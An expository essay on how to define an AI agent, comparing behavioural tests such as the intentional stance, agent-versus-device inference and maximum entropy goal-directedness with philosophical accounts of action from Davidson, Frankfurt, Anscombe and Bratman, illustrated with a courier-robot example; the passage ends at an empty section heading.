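# What makes an AI system an agent, and whether to build agents or non-agentic systems

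## Policies, predictors and decision-makers

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. People apply the word to chess programs, delivery robots and language models that operate a web browser, and the *Intelligent Agents* lecture slides for a standard textbook also list thermostats. Many other programs are useful without seeming to pursue a goal, such as one that finds the postcode for an address or a weather model that outputs a chance of rain. Engineers, philosophers and decision theorists still disagree about where the line between the two groups is and whether it is sharp.

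What makes a system an agent is a separate question from whether designers should build agents. Agency might consist of a pattern in the system's behaviour, an arrangement inside it, or both. Designers could often build something else: a tool AI, which computes and displays answers or plans and leaves the acting to people; an oracle, which only answers questions; or a predictor, which outputs probabilities of events or continuations of data and does not select its outputs for their effects. A definition of agency does not settle whether to build agents, but it does affect the choice. If agency lies wholly in what a system does, a designer can avoid it by restricting what the system does. If it lies in inner organisation, the designer has to know how the system is organised inside, and in a neural network that organisation comes from training rather than being written by hand.

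Provisionally, an agent is a system that selects its actions by how well they serve a goal. Most of the difficulty with this definition is in deciding what counts as selecting.

### One policy, many programs

Any system that turns inputs into outputs has a policy, meaning a rule that gives an output for every input or history of inputs. It can be written as a function f : P* → A, where P* is the set of all finite sequences of inputs the system might receive and A is the set of available actions. If the policy is random, f gives a probability for each action. The definition deliberately leaves out how the system arrives at its output. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig call the mathematical function the "agent function" and the code that implements it on a real machine the "agent program", and they warn readers to keep the two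 distinct.

Their simple example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If there is dirt, it sucks it up, and otherwise it moves to the other square. One can write this policy as a three-line program or as a table that lists an action for each input history, which grows without limit as the histories lengthen. Similarly, engineers once looked up square roots in printed tables, and calculators now compute them with a five-line program for Newton's method.

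A slightly richer case is a courier robot in a building of 25 rooms, five by five, with a door between each pair of adjoining rooms. Before every move the robot receives its position, its destination and a list of the doors now open. It then moves north, south, east or west, and the run ends at the destination. Engineers could build it in at least four ways:

- As a table, with one stored move for every combination of position, destination and open doors (more than 600 trillion rows).
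- As a fixed rule: go east or west until the column is right, then north or south, and where a closed door blocks the way, take the next open door clockwise.
- As a route planner, which holds a map, works out where each move would lead, compares the possible routes and outputs the first step of the shortest.
- As a predictor of human couriers. A network trained on their delivery records gives a probability that a human would make each of the four moves next, and the motors carry out the likeliest.

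These systems can behave differently. Suppose the robot needs to go east, finds the eastern door closed and takes the southern door into a dead end. The fixed rule sends it back north and then south again, forever, while the planner would take another route if there was one. But the systems can also have the same policy. If an engineer ran the planner once on every possible input and copied its answers into the table, the table would have exactly the same policy as the planner. A perfect predictor of human couriers would have that policy too if the couriers always took the shortest route and broke ties as the planner does.

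Russell and Norvig hold that once you specify the agent function, you have said "more or less everything there is to say about the agent". Much of the dispute over agency is about whether they are right. The table and the planner, for example, always make the same moves, but only the planner compares routes.

### The textbook ladder

The same chapter orders agent programs from simplest to most complex. Russell and Norvig call all of them agents because they use the word for anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. They acknowledge that this covers even a pocket calculator, which could be said to choose to display 4 when somebody types 2 + 2. They object only that this description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis, so what each program adds to the previous one matters more than the label.

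The table-driven program records every input it receives and looks up the action listed for the whole sequence so far. With |P| possible inputs and a lifetime of T steps, its table needs |P| + |P|² + … + |P|^T entries. For chess, that is at least 10^150 entries, so the design is only of theoretical interest.

A simple reflex program drops the record and applies condition–action rules to the current input alone: if the car in front is braking, brake. The vacuum cleaner works like this, and ignoring the past cuts the number of cases it has to cover from 4^T to 4. The current input then has to be enough by itself. Without its location sensor, the vacuum cleaner cannot tell which way to go from a clean square, and a rule of "move left" fails forever if it happens to start on the left. (Tossing a coin gets it across in two steps on average.)

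The model-based reflex program adds an internal state, which it updates using stored knowledge of how the world changes on its own and how the program's actions change it. A self-driving taxi can then tell brake lights from ordinary tail lights by comparing one video frame with the previous one. Such a program has a world model, an internal representation from which a system can work out what an action would lead to. But it uses the model only to estimate the current state of the world, and still picks its action by rule.

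At a road junction, however, which way to turn depends on the passenger's destination as well as the taxi's location. A goal-based program stores this destination, uses the model to predict what each action would lead to, and outputs an action that leads to the goal. When the route is long, it has to search by generating several candidate plans and evaluating them to choose one. This is the first program on the ladder that contains options and something to judge them by. It is also more flexible than a reflex program. Sending the taxi somewhere new only requires changing the stored destination, whereas a reflex taxi would need new rules for when to turn and when to go straight. If it starts to rain, the program can revise its estimate of how well the brakes work, and every decision that depends on braking changes with it.

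A goal only divides outcomes into successes and failures. The utility-based program instead assigns each outcome a number, its utility, so that it can trade speed against safety or weigh the likelihood of success against its importance. It calculates the expected utility of each action by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the products. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

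The courier's table and fixed rule belong at the bottom of this ladder. The planner is goal-based, or utility-based if it scores routes by length. The predictor is harder to place because, although it has the form of a reflex program and maps the current input straight to a move, the trained network could compute almost anything in between.

The ladder doesn't rank systems by how well they behave, either. Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and the layout of the two squares is known in advance. Russell and Norvig claim that the three-line reflex program is then perfectly rational, because no other program has a higher expected score. The program contains no utility function. If each move loses a point, the same code becomes irrational, because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean. Rationality in this sense depends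 on both the policy and the performance measure someone chooses for it, so it reveals little about how the system works internally.

Behaviour can also look more thoughtful than it is. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times if the caterpillar keeps being moved. Someone who had watched only undisturbed wasps might well have credited them with foresight. This is one reason formal tests of agency look at what a system does when its circumstances change.

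### Learning to predict and learning from reward

Engineers can write any of these programs by hand, but now they more often train a neural network, and the result depends heavily on what the training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) compares the two main training methods. In supervised learning, the learner receives examples (x, y), with the inputs x drawn from a fixed distribution D. It looks for a function h that minimises the expected loss, Σ D(x) L(y, h(x)), where L measures how far the output h(x) is from the correct answer y. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries an action x, receives a reward R(x) instead of a correct answer, and looks for the action x* with the highest reward.

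Their illustration is a person walking around with a mobile phone, looking for reception. The signal bars show how good the current spot is but not which direction is better, so the person has to explore, trying some bad spots to find the best one. The two methods also require different kinds of accuracy. A predictor has to be accurate wherever inputs are common, but a function that approximates R badly almost everywhere can still be used to find x* if its peak is in the right place. Any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement task by treating low loss as high reward, but there is no general way to turn a reinforcement task into a supervised one.

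If engineers train the courier robot to predict human couriers, every departure from what the human did counts as an error, even where the human took a wrong turn. If they instead give it a reward for arriving and a small penalty for each move, training strengthens whatever behavior gets the parcel delivered, including routes that no human took. The predictor's score depends on how well its outputs match records they cannot change, while the reward depends on the results of the robot's moves.

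Barto and Dietterich give a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always produces agents. They describe it as a combination of search and long-term memory. For example, a person who has once found a spot with good phone reception goes straight back to it next time. The search shrinks with experience and may disappear. A network trained by reward could therefore end up close to a reflex program, having compared alternatives only during training.

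### Language models in a loop

Language models start out as predictors. Training raises the probability that they give to the next piece of text, and developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards. At first, developers turned these models into what people would call agents without training them further. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) kept the weights of PaLM-540B fixed and prompted it with one to six worked examples that alternated thoughts, actions and observations. The model continued in the same format. Ordinary program code executed each action, such as a Wikipedia search, and added the result to the text for the model to continue from. This surrounding code, which decides when to call the model and what to do with its outputs, is called a scaffold.

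In their notation, the action at step t depends on the context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_t), which is the whole history of observations and actions. The mapping from context to action is a policy in the sense above. Thoughts also count as actions, but they change only the context.

The prompted model beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several Wikipedia passages to answer, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% that the same model reached by reasoning without actions. In one frequent failure, much like the wasp's, the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. The network itself was unchanged and still produced likely continuations of a text, but the scaffold now carried out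 some of them as actions.

Industry usage developed around this loop. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, reports that he crowdsourced 211 definitions before settling on one for agents based on large language models (LLMs): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The loop stops when the goal is met, and another model may set the goal. Willison also shows that the term has long been hard to define. He quotes a 1994 survey in which Michael Wooldridge repeated Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. OpenAI uses the term more loosely. In October 2025, Willison noted a press pack in which the company defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user", which would cover much ordinary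 software.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws a more useful distinction between workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the order of steps, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools. It advises developers to look for the simplest solution, which may mean not building an agentic system at all, because agents tend to cost more and respond more slowly, and their errors can compound.

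*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives a much stricter definition. It defines an agent as a system with a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment and a "policy generator" that produces courses of action at runtime. Neither a language model that answers isolated prompts nor a robot that follows a preset path qualifies. Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures through planners to open-ended generators, and he reserves the word "agency" for the open-ended generators. The courier's route planner, a textbook goal-based agent, would not qualify because engineers gave it a complete map in advance.

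Foster concedes that a trained model is a fixed function when it runs, but this applies more widely than he recognizes. The model, scaffold and memory together also assign an output, or a probability for each output, to every possible history. Their policy, in the sense of f : P* → A, was therefore fixed before anybody typed in a goal. At runtime, the system creates a plan and uses it to compute its output. Foster's distinction is therefore between kinds of program, and two systems on opposite sides of it could in principle share a policy.

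Anyone deciding which products count as agents needs a more workable test. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of such systems, leaves the term undefined and selects systems by their properties. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), included 67 systems based on a combination of four properties: reaching a goal without precise instructions, affecting the world directly, acting as if in pursuit of an objective, and long-term planning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed the properties to autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality, and required all four. It also set practical thresholds for some of them, such as at least three tool calls without human help and write access to a computer. Thirty systems met these requirements and further conditions on impact and availability. A footnote explains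 that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and do not imply human-like intention.

Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no experiments on the products, which is reasonable for a catalogue. Their four criteria for agency cover what a product can do and what it has access to, but not how it computes its next step. An impossibly large lookup table with write access to a computer could therefore meet all four. The courier robot would fail at least one, even with the route planner inside it, because it does only one narrow job.

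## Agency read off from behaviour

An outsider can usually see what a system does but not how it computes its next step. One family of theories holds that behaviour is enough to identify an agent, because a system is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to predict or explain what it does. On this view, an observer could classify the courier robot without opening it up, by watching its deliveries and, in some versions of the theory, rearranging the doors to see how it responds.

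### The intentional stance

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances an observer can take to predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, the observer works from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. In the design stance, the observer relies on how the system is supposed to work, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, the observer assigns beliefs and desires to the system and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with them would do. Someone playing chess against a computer has little choice but to take the intentional stance, because working through the program by hand would take far too long. It is easy, though, to guess that the computer will capture an undefended queen. For Dennett, an observer may assign goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its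 behaviour.

The obvious worry is that if a system is an agent whenever we can describe it as having beliefs and goals, then everything is an agent. We can say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even a broken thermostat, whose output always sets the room to 20°, can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20°. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

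Dennett's view can exclude the rock because it compares the intentional description with the alternatives. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. The thermostat is much harder to classify, because "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Dennett calls it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. But how helpful a description is also depends on who is using it and what they already know. Formal versions of the idea try to replace the observer's judgement of helpfulness with a calculation.

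### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. If the system is a device, a function maps the history so far directly to probabilities for its next output. If it is an agent, its outputs come from a policy that usually takes the best action for some utility function, but takes some other action with probability ε.

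The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to expect, so each hypothesis is a weighted average over many candidates:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here x and y stand for the whole sequences of inputs and outputs, π_u(y | x) is the probability that an imperfect optimiser of u would produce those outputs, and the weights w in each average add up to 1. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

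P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

Suppose an observer watches the courier robot make 10 moves without knowing where it is going. There are 25 possible destinations, each with a weight of 1/25, and all 10 moves lead towards only one of them. If an agent makes each such move with probability 0.9, M_g is about 1/25 × 0.9^10, or 0.014, because the other destinations add very little. A device that picks one of the four directions at random would produce the same run with probability 0.25^10, or about one in a million. The odds favour the agent by about 14,600 to 1.

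Random movement is a weak alternative, though. Suppose instead that the robot senses whether the doors ahead and to its left are open, and has a fixed response (ahead, left, right or back) to each of the four combinations. There are 4^4 = 256 such rules. If one of them fits the run as well as the destination does, with a probability of 0.9 per move, the odds in favour of an agent fall to 256/25, or about 10 to 1. The agent hypothesis is now favoured only because there are fewer destinations than rules. If one of the four combinations never came up during the run, four rules would fit equally well and the odds would be below 3 to 1. Watching the same run again would not help, since both hypotheses predict the same moves, so the observer would have to close a door or start the robot somewhere else.

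Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could only be to reach one of the balloons. A device responded to the type of cell in front and the last move made, which gives 24 situations and more than 10^14 possible rules. The method classified both running in circles for 25 steps and turning at walls as device behaviour with near certainty. It classified going straight to the magenta balloon as agent behaviour, with odds of about 940 to 1. The odds rose to roughly 98,000 to 1 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach and getting there at all was strong evidence of a goal.

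Two other runs show that the result depends heavily on which hypotheses are compared. In one, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis explained this better than an agent with a fixed goal did, but an agent that occasionally switches goals explained it far better than either. In the other, the triangle made 100 random moves. The device hypothesis received a probability of 0.92, even though neither hypothesis had predicted the moves well, because the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

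The weights are also difficult to set in general. A natural choice is to weight each device by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. But a device's program can be a general-purpose optimiser with a goal plugged in, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, and the agent hypothesis can never be favoured by more than the corresponding fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But agents are not penalised for the computation their optimisation requires, so everything may then start to look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose counting the length of the goal twice, which is reasonable, but it is hard to see what would make it the correct choice.

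### Adapting when actions work differently

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so an observer could mistake it for an agent that wants the water stopped. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

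Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 for reaching it. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this, it should start going left. It should also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips to the opposite square.

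To capture this, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism, meaning the rule that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, that of X is the chance of slipping, and that of U is where the cheese tends to be. An experimenter then proceeds as follows:

1. Fix every variable and mechanism except two, vary one of the two, and check whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair.
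2. For each arrow between mechanisms, test whether it is "terminal". The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule is terminal because the rule still responds when U has no further effects, and stops responding when D no longer affects anything.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

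If the mouse's position did not affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. The arrow from the ice to the decision rule is therefore not terminal, and the mouse's position matters only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies agents correctly, but only under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change every mechanism, and every agent must know about each change and respond optimally. The procedure also fails when agents share a utility. For example, it identifies a human and a robot assistant as one agent if both act on the human's preferences.

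The method can nevertheless correct mistakes in safety analysis. An earlier paper proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers usually train such a model on past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their criterion, such a system would therefore be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

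### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction but replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, had come to see a problem with the earlier procedure, which does not define what makes something a mechanism. One can model essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

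Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a utility function U that the system might be optimising. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a family of models that runs from worst to best, with a purely random policy in between. They pick the model that best predicts the system's actual policy π and measure how much better it does than a uniform guess:

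MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

In this formula, π′ ranges over the family of models, Pa_D is the information available at decision D, |D| is the number of options, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. For a single decision, each model chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The action is random when β = 0, and the best action becomes more likely as β rises.

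Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is −0.50. A coin toss gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Random behaviour scores zero, as does any behaviour that has no effect on U. Longer tasks have higher maximum scores because they give more chances to see evidence of a goal.

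MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which the route to the goal runs beside a cliff and wind sometimes pushes the system towards the edge. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, but 16.8 when it was three squares and 18.9 when it was four. The larger goals gave lower scores because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of having aimed at it. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that gave the highest score. This score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be aiming only at those.

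The scores are very sensitive to noise. A policy that made a random move 10% of the time scored 2.4 under the environment's own reward, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. One likely reason is that the models in the family make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies were just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. The 10% policy still scored 26.1 under the best utility function that the network found.

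### A thermostat, a frozen policy and a language model

The three criteria give different results even for a thermostat. For Orseau and colleagues, it is a borderline case. If its choice between on and off always moves the room towards the set temperature, its MEG for a single decision is 0.69, the same as for the mouse that always goes to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch it on when the room is cold, so by their criterion it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The change would not affect the thermostat's MEG. The thermostat would now make the worst choice every time, and a policy that reliably gets the worst outcome scores as high as one that reliably gets the best. MacDermott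 and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

The two accounts disagree even more sharply about a trained policy whose weights no longer change. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network maps a position directly to a move, without any search. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so the network is a strong candidate for the intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues hold that such a policy is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They regard the training process as the agent, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness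 from the process that creates them. This plausibly explains where the goal came from, but it is awkward for anyone worried about what the policy will do after deployment, when training has ended and the policy may still be pursuing the goal very competently.

Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are usually frozen too, but they can learn about changes from their context. If the prompt explains that the button marked "delete" now saves a file, a capable model will probably press it to save. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the criterion of Kenton and colleagues, and accordingly attributes "contextual" adaptation to language models and none to thermostats. It also requires a system to represent how actions lead to outcomes, which is a condition on its inner workings. But one could equally say that the model's policy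 stays the same and only its input has changed. The courier's route planner raises the same problem. It responds when a door closes, but whether it meets the criterion depends on whether the doors count as inputs or as part of how the world works. A table copied from the planner would be classified the same way.

The difficulty with MEG is choosing what to measure. If the goal can be about the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function always favours exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. An evaluator would have to choose something the text affects, such as whether an order on a shopping site goes through, and include the user's instruction among the variables, since the goal changes with it.

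A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it is not pursuing the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, tries to separate these causes. It defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has. For example, a model is not fully goal-directed if it can add up distances when asked but guesses at the shortest route when it has a parcel to deliver. Across four tasks, most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. The models were all available by April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the method should still apply.

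*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also begins with capability tests, then changes the environment to see which changes affect the agent's behaviour. The behaviour held up when the researchers transformed the task without making it harder, and when the agent had to reach intermediate goals, as one would expect of a system organised around an outcome. However, goal-like cues unrelated to the task also affected its behaviour, which one would not expect if it were simply trying to reach the goal. The researchers then examined the agent's internal activations for information about the goal, so they evidently did not think behaviour alone was enough.

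### Boundaries and permitted goals

Abel and colleagues argue that no test of this kind can give an absolute answer. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They claim that each of these four properties depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

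An observer could draw the boundary of a person using a stick to include the stick or leave it out. In a learning system built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or just the last few layers, and the optimal policy can differ between the two. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. In their example, a learning system has an "actor" that selects actions and a "critic" that estimates the reward for each action. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different utilities, while a coarser model contains only one. Adaptation also depends on the observer's description, because a policy that responds to its inputs can also be described as a fixed function.

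The choice of goals matters most for the behavioural view. A utility function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show which goal a system has. Some further principle has to rule out trivial goals.

One reply is that moving the boundary only changes which system one is asking about. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, so the answers for them may differ. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their case does not rest on the boundary alone. Others have tried to find the boundary in the system itself. In his thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) looks for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. This criterion would pick out living organisms but also soap bubbles, and he does not define the pursuit of goals.

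A better reply about goals is that allowing silly ones weakens the case for agency. Suppose the observer of the courier robot allows goals of the form "make exactly these 10 moves". Every run fits one of these goals perfectly. But if all 4^10 of them share the weight equally, each gets 1/4^10, so the agent hypothesis does no better than a device that moves at random, and the odds are 1 to 1. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions.

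This rules out trivial goals but does not remove the dependence on a frame. In the case with 256 rules, an observer who knew that parcels only ever go to five of the rooms would get odds of 51 to 1 instead of 10 to 1 from the same 10 moves. More evidence will make two such observers agree only if the agent and device hypotheses predict different behaviour in some situation and someone puts the robot in it. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power, the idea behind Dennett's stance, could become a principle for choosing frames. They have not worked this out, and they describe their argument as philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof. If the suggestion succeeds, agency would still be relative to a frame, but the choice of frame would no longer be arbitrary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) instead takes the dependence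 on the observer as a reason to seek an account of how agents initiate their actions.

These tests can miss a goal, which is the most serious problem for anyone using them to check that a system is safe. If a policy is strongly directed towards a variable that nobody thought to measure, its MEG may be misleadingly low, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean there isn't one. They suggest that reverse-engineering the algorithm a network has learned might reveal which variables its goals concern, but in 2024 they considered the methods too immature and behavioural measures more practical for the time being.

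## Agency as inner organisation

The main rival to the behavioural view holds that a system is an agent because of how it produces its behaviour. On this view, two courier robots could make the same moves on every delivery though only one is an agent. Most philosophers of action think about people in roughly this way. If a woman's arm goes up, it matters whether she raised it or somebody tickled her in her sleep, even if the movements look the same. Philosophers disagree about what has to happen inside a person for a movement to count as an action, and a machine would have to meet quite different requirements under their different accounts.

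### Reasons as causes

The most widely accepted answer is the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson defended in 1963. He held that an action has a "primary reason", made up of a desire for some end and a belief that the action will achieve it, and that this reason causes the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He might also want cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip sensible, but Larry goes for the haircut. According to Davidson, this can only be explained by saying that his desire for a haircut caused him to go and his desire for soda did not.

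A goal can therefore fit behaviour perfectly without helping to produce it. Suppose the courier robot is taking a parcel to a room that also contains its charger. Every move serves delivery and charging equally well, so an observer of this one trip cannot tell which goal the robot has, but an engineer could check which one the planner is using. To satisfy Davidson, a machine would need one state that represents the goal, another that represents what each move leads to, and a process in which the two together produce the move. The route planner has something like this, but the fixed rule does not, even on trips where it makes the same moves.

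Some philosophers think that reasons can explain actions without causing them. On their view, Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy if she would still eat it were it less delicious but would not eat it were it unhealthy. If they are right, an observer could settle the robot's case by moving the charger to another room, and the inner view differs much less from the behavioural one. A causal theorist will ask why Mary would behave in these ways. The obvious answer is that her desire to be healthy affects what she eats.

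Some AI systems store their apparent beliefs and desires as text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents such as the characters that Park and colleagues created for the simulated town of Smallville. The program uses a language model to form a plan from the agent's stored beliefs and desires, much as people ordinarily explain each other's actions by what they believe and want. This seems to fit Davidson's account of action, but someone would still have to check that the stored sentences cause the agent's behaviour. If an engineer changed "wants a haircut" to "wants cream soda" and the character still went to the barber, the original sentence was probably not its reason for going.

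### Deviant causes and guidance

A belief and a desire can also cause a movement in the wrong way, so that it achieves what the person wants but isn't intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be free of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that loosening his grip would free him, and this thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains.

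The same thing could happen to the courier robot. Suppose its planner calculates that the best move is west, and the calculation draws so much power that a steering motor fails and swings the robot west. The stored goal and map caused the correct move, but the robot did not select it in any useful sense.

One popular solution requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. This rules out both cases because the climber would have released his hands in the same way if the rope had been stickier, and the failing motor would have swung the robot west even if the best route had been east. But no solution has general support, and Davidson himself doubted that anyone could fully analyse intentional action in causal terms. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue the causal theory and start from the intuition that agents control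 what they do.

Di Nucci takes this idea from Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1978 that a movement is an action if the agent guides it as it happens. Guiding something need not involve any effort. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car because he would correct it if it started to drift. Frankfurt also thought that a spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them with strings.

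Guidance is the easiest of these requirements for a machine to meet, because it takes only a process that detects and corrects deviations. Even the courier's table might pass, because it receives the robot's position before each move and so gets the robot back on course after a push. But Frankfurt distinguished guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism inside it. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, and the body regulates this well, but the person isn't doing it. In a robot, every correction comes from some mechanism, and it is unclear which mechanisms would count as the robot itself.

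### The question "Why?" and the role of plans

Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions by asking "Why?" as a request for a reason for acting. In her best-known example, a man asked why he is moving his arms up and down answers that he is operating a pump. He is operating it to pump water, and he is pumping the water because it is poisoned and he wants to kill the people in the house. His answers arrange what he is doing into means and ends. If he replied "I was not aware I was doing that" to one of the questions, he would not be doing that thing intentionally. He knows what he is doing without having to watch himself. His knowledge is the standard for the action, so if his hand slips, the mistake is in what he did, not in what he thought he was doing.

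Anscombe's account requires the answer to "Why?" to come from the same representation that shapes the action. A language model can answer at any length, but if it rereads its earlier output and writes a plausible reason for it, it is explaining that output as an onlooker would. The courier's planner can meet this requirement, since an engineer could add a line of code that prints "east, to get to the next room, to get to room 14" directly from the route the robot is following. If a wheel slips, the robot has departed from its own plan. But the robot does not recognise itself as doing any of this, which Anscombe also requires. Her critics think she asks too much even of people. Davidson pointed out that someone pressing hard to make ten carbon copies can make them intentionally without knowing whether all ten are coming out.

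Michael Bratman objected to Davidson that desires and beliefs do not settle what a person will do. Someone can want clean teeth, believe that this requires a visit to the dentist, and still not go until she intends to. Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans. An intention allows a person who finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive to choose one and stop deliberating. If she chooses Daytona Beach, she can then book a hotel there, which would be pointless if she expected to change her mind. Intentions can serve these purposes only if people do not readily reconsider them.

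The courier's planner recalculates its route before every move, so it has no intentions in this sense. When several routes are equally short, it can switch between them at any move, and a second robot that has gone ahead to hold a door open may wait needlessly. To meet Bratman's requirement, the planner would have to store its route and reconsider only when something important changed. Many scaffolds for language models keep a written to-do list, which could serve the same purpose if it limits what the model considers next. Bratman's argument is about beings with limited time to think. A machine that could replan instantly would have less need to decide in advance, but other systems working with it would still need to know what it was going to do.

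### Simple organisms and learning machines

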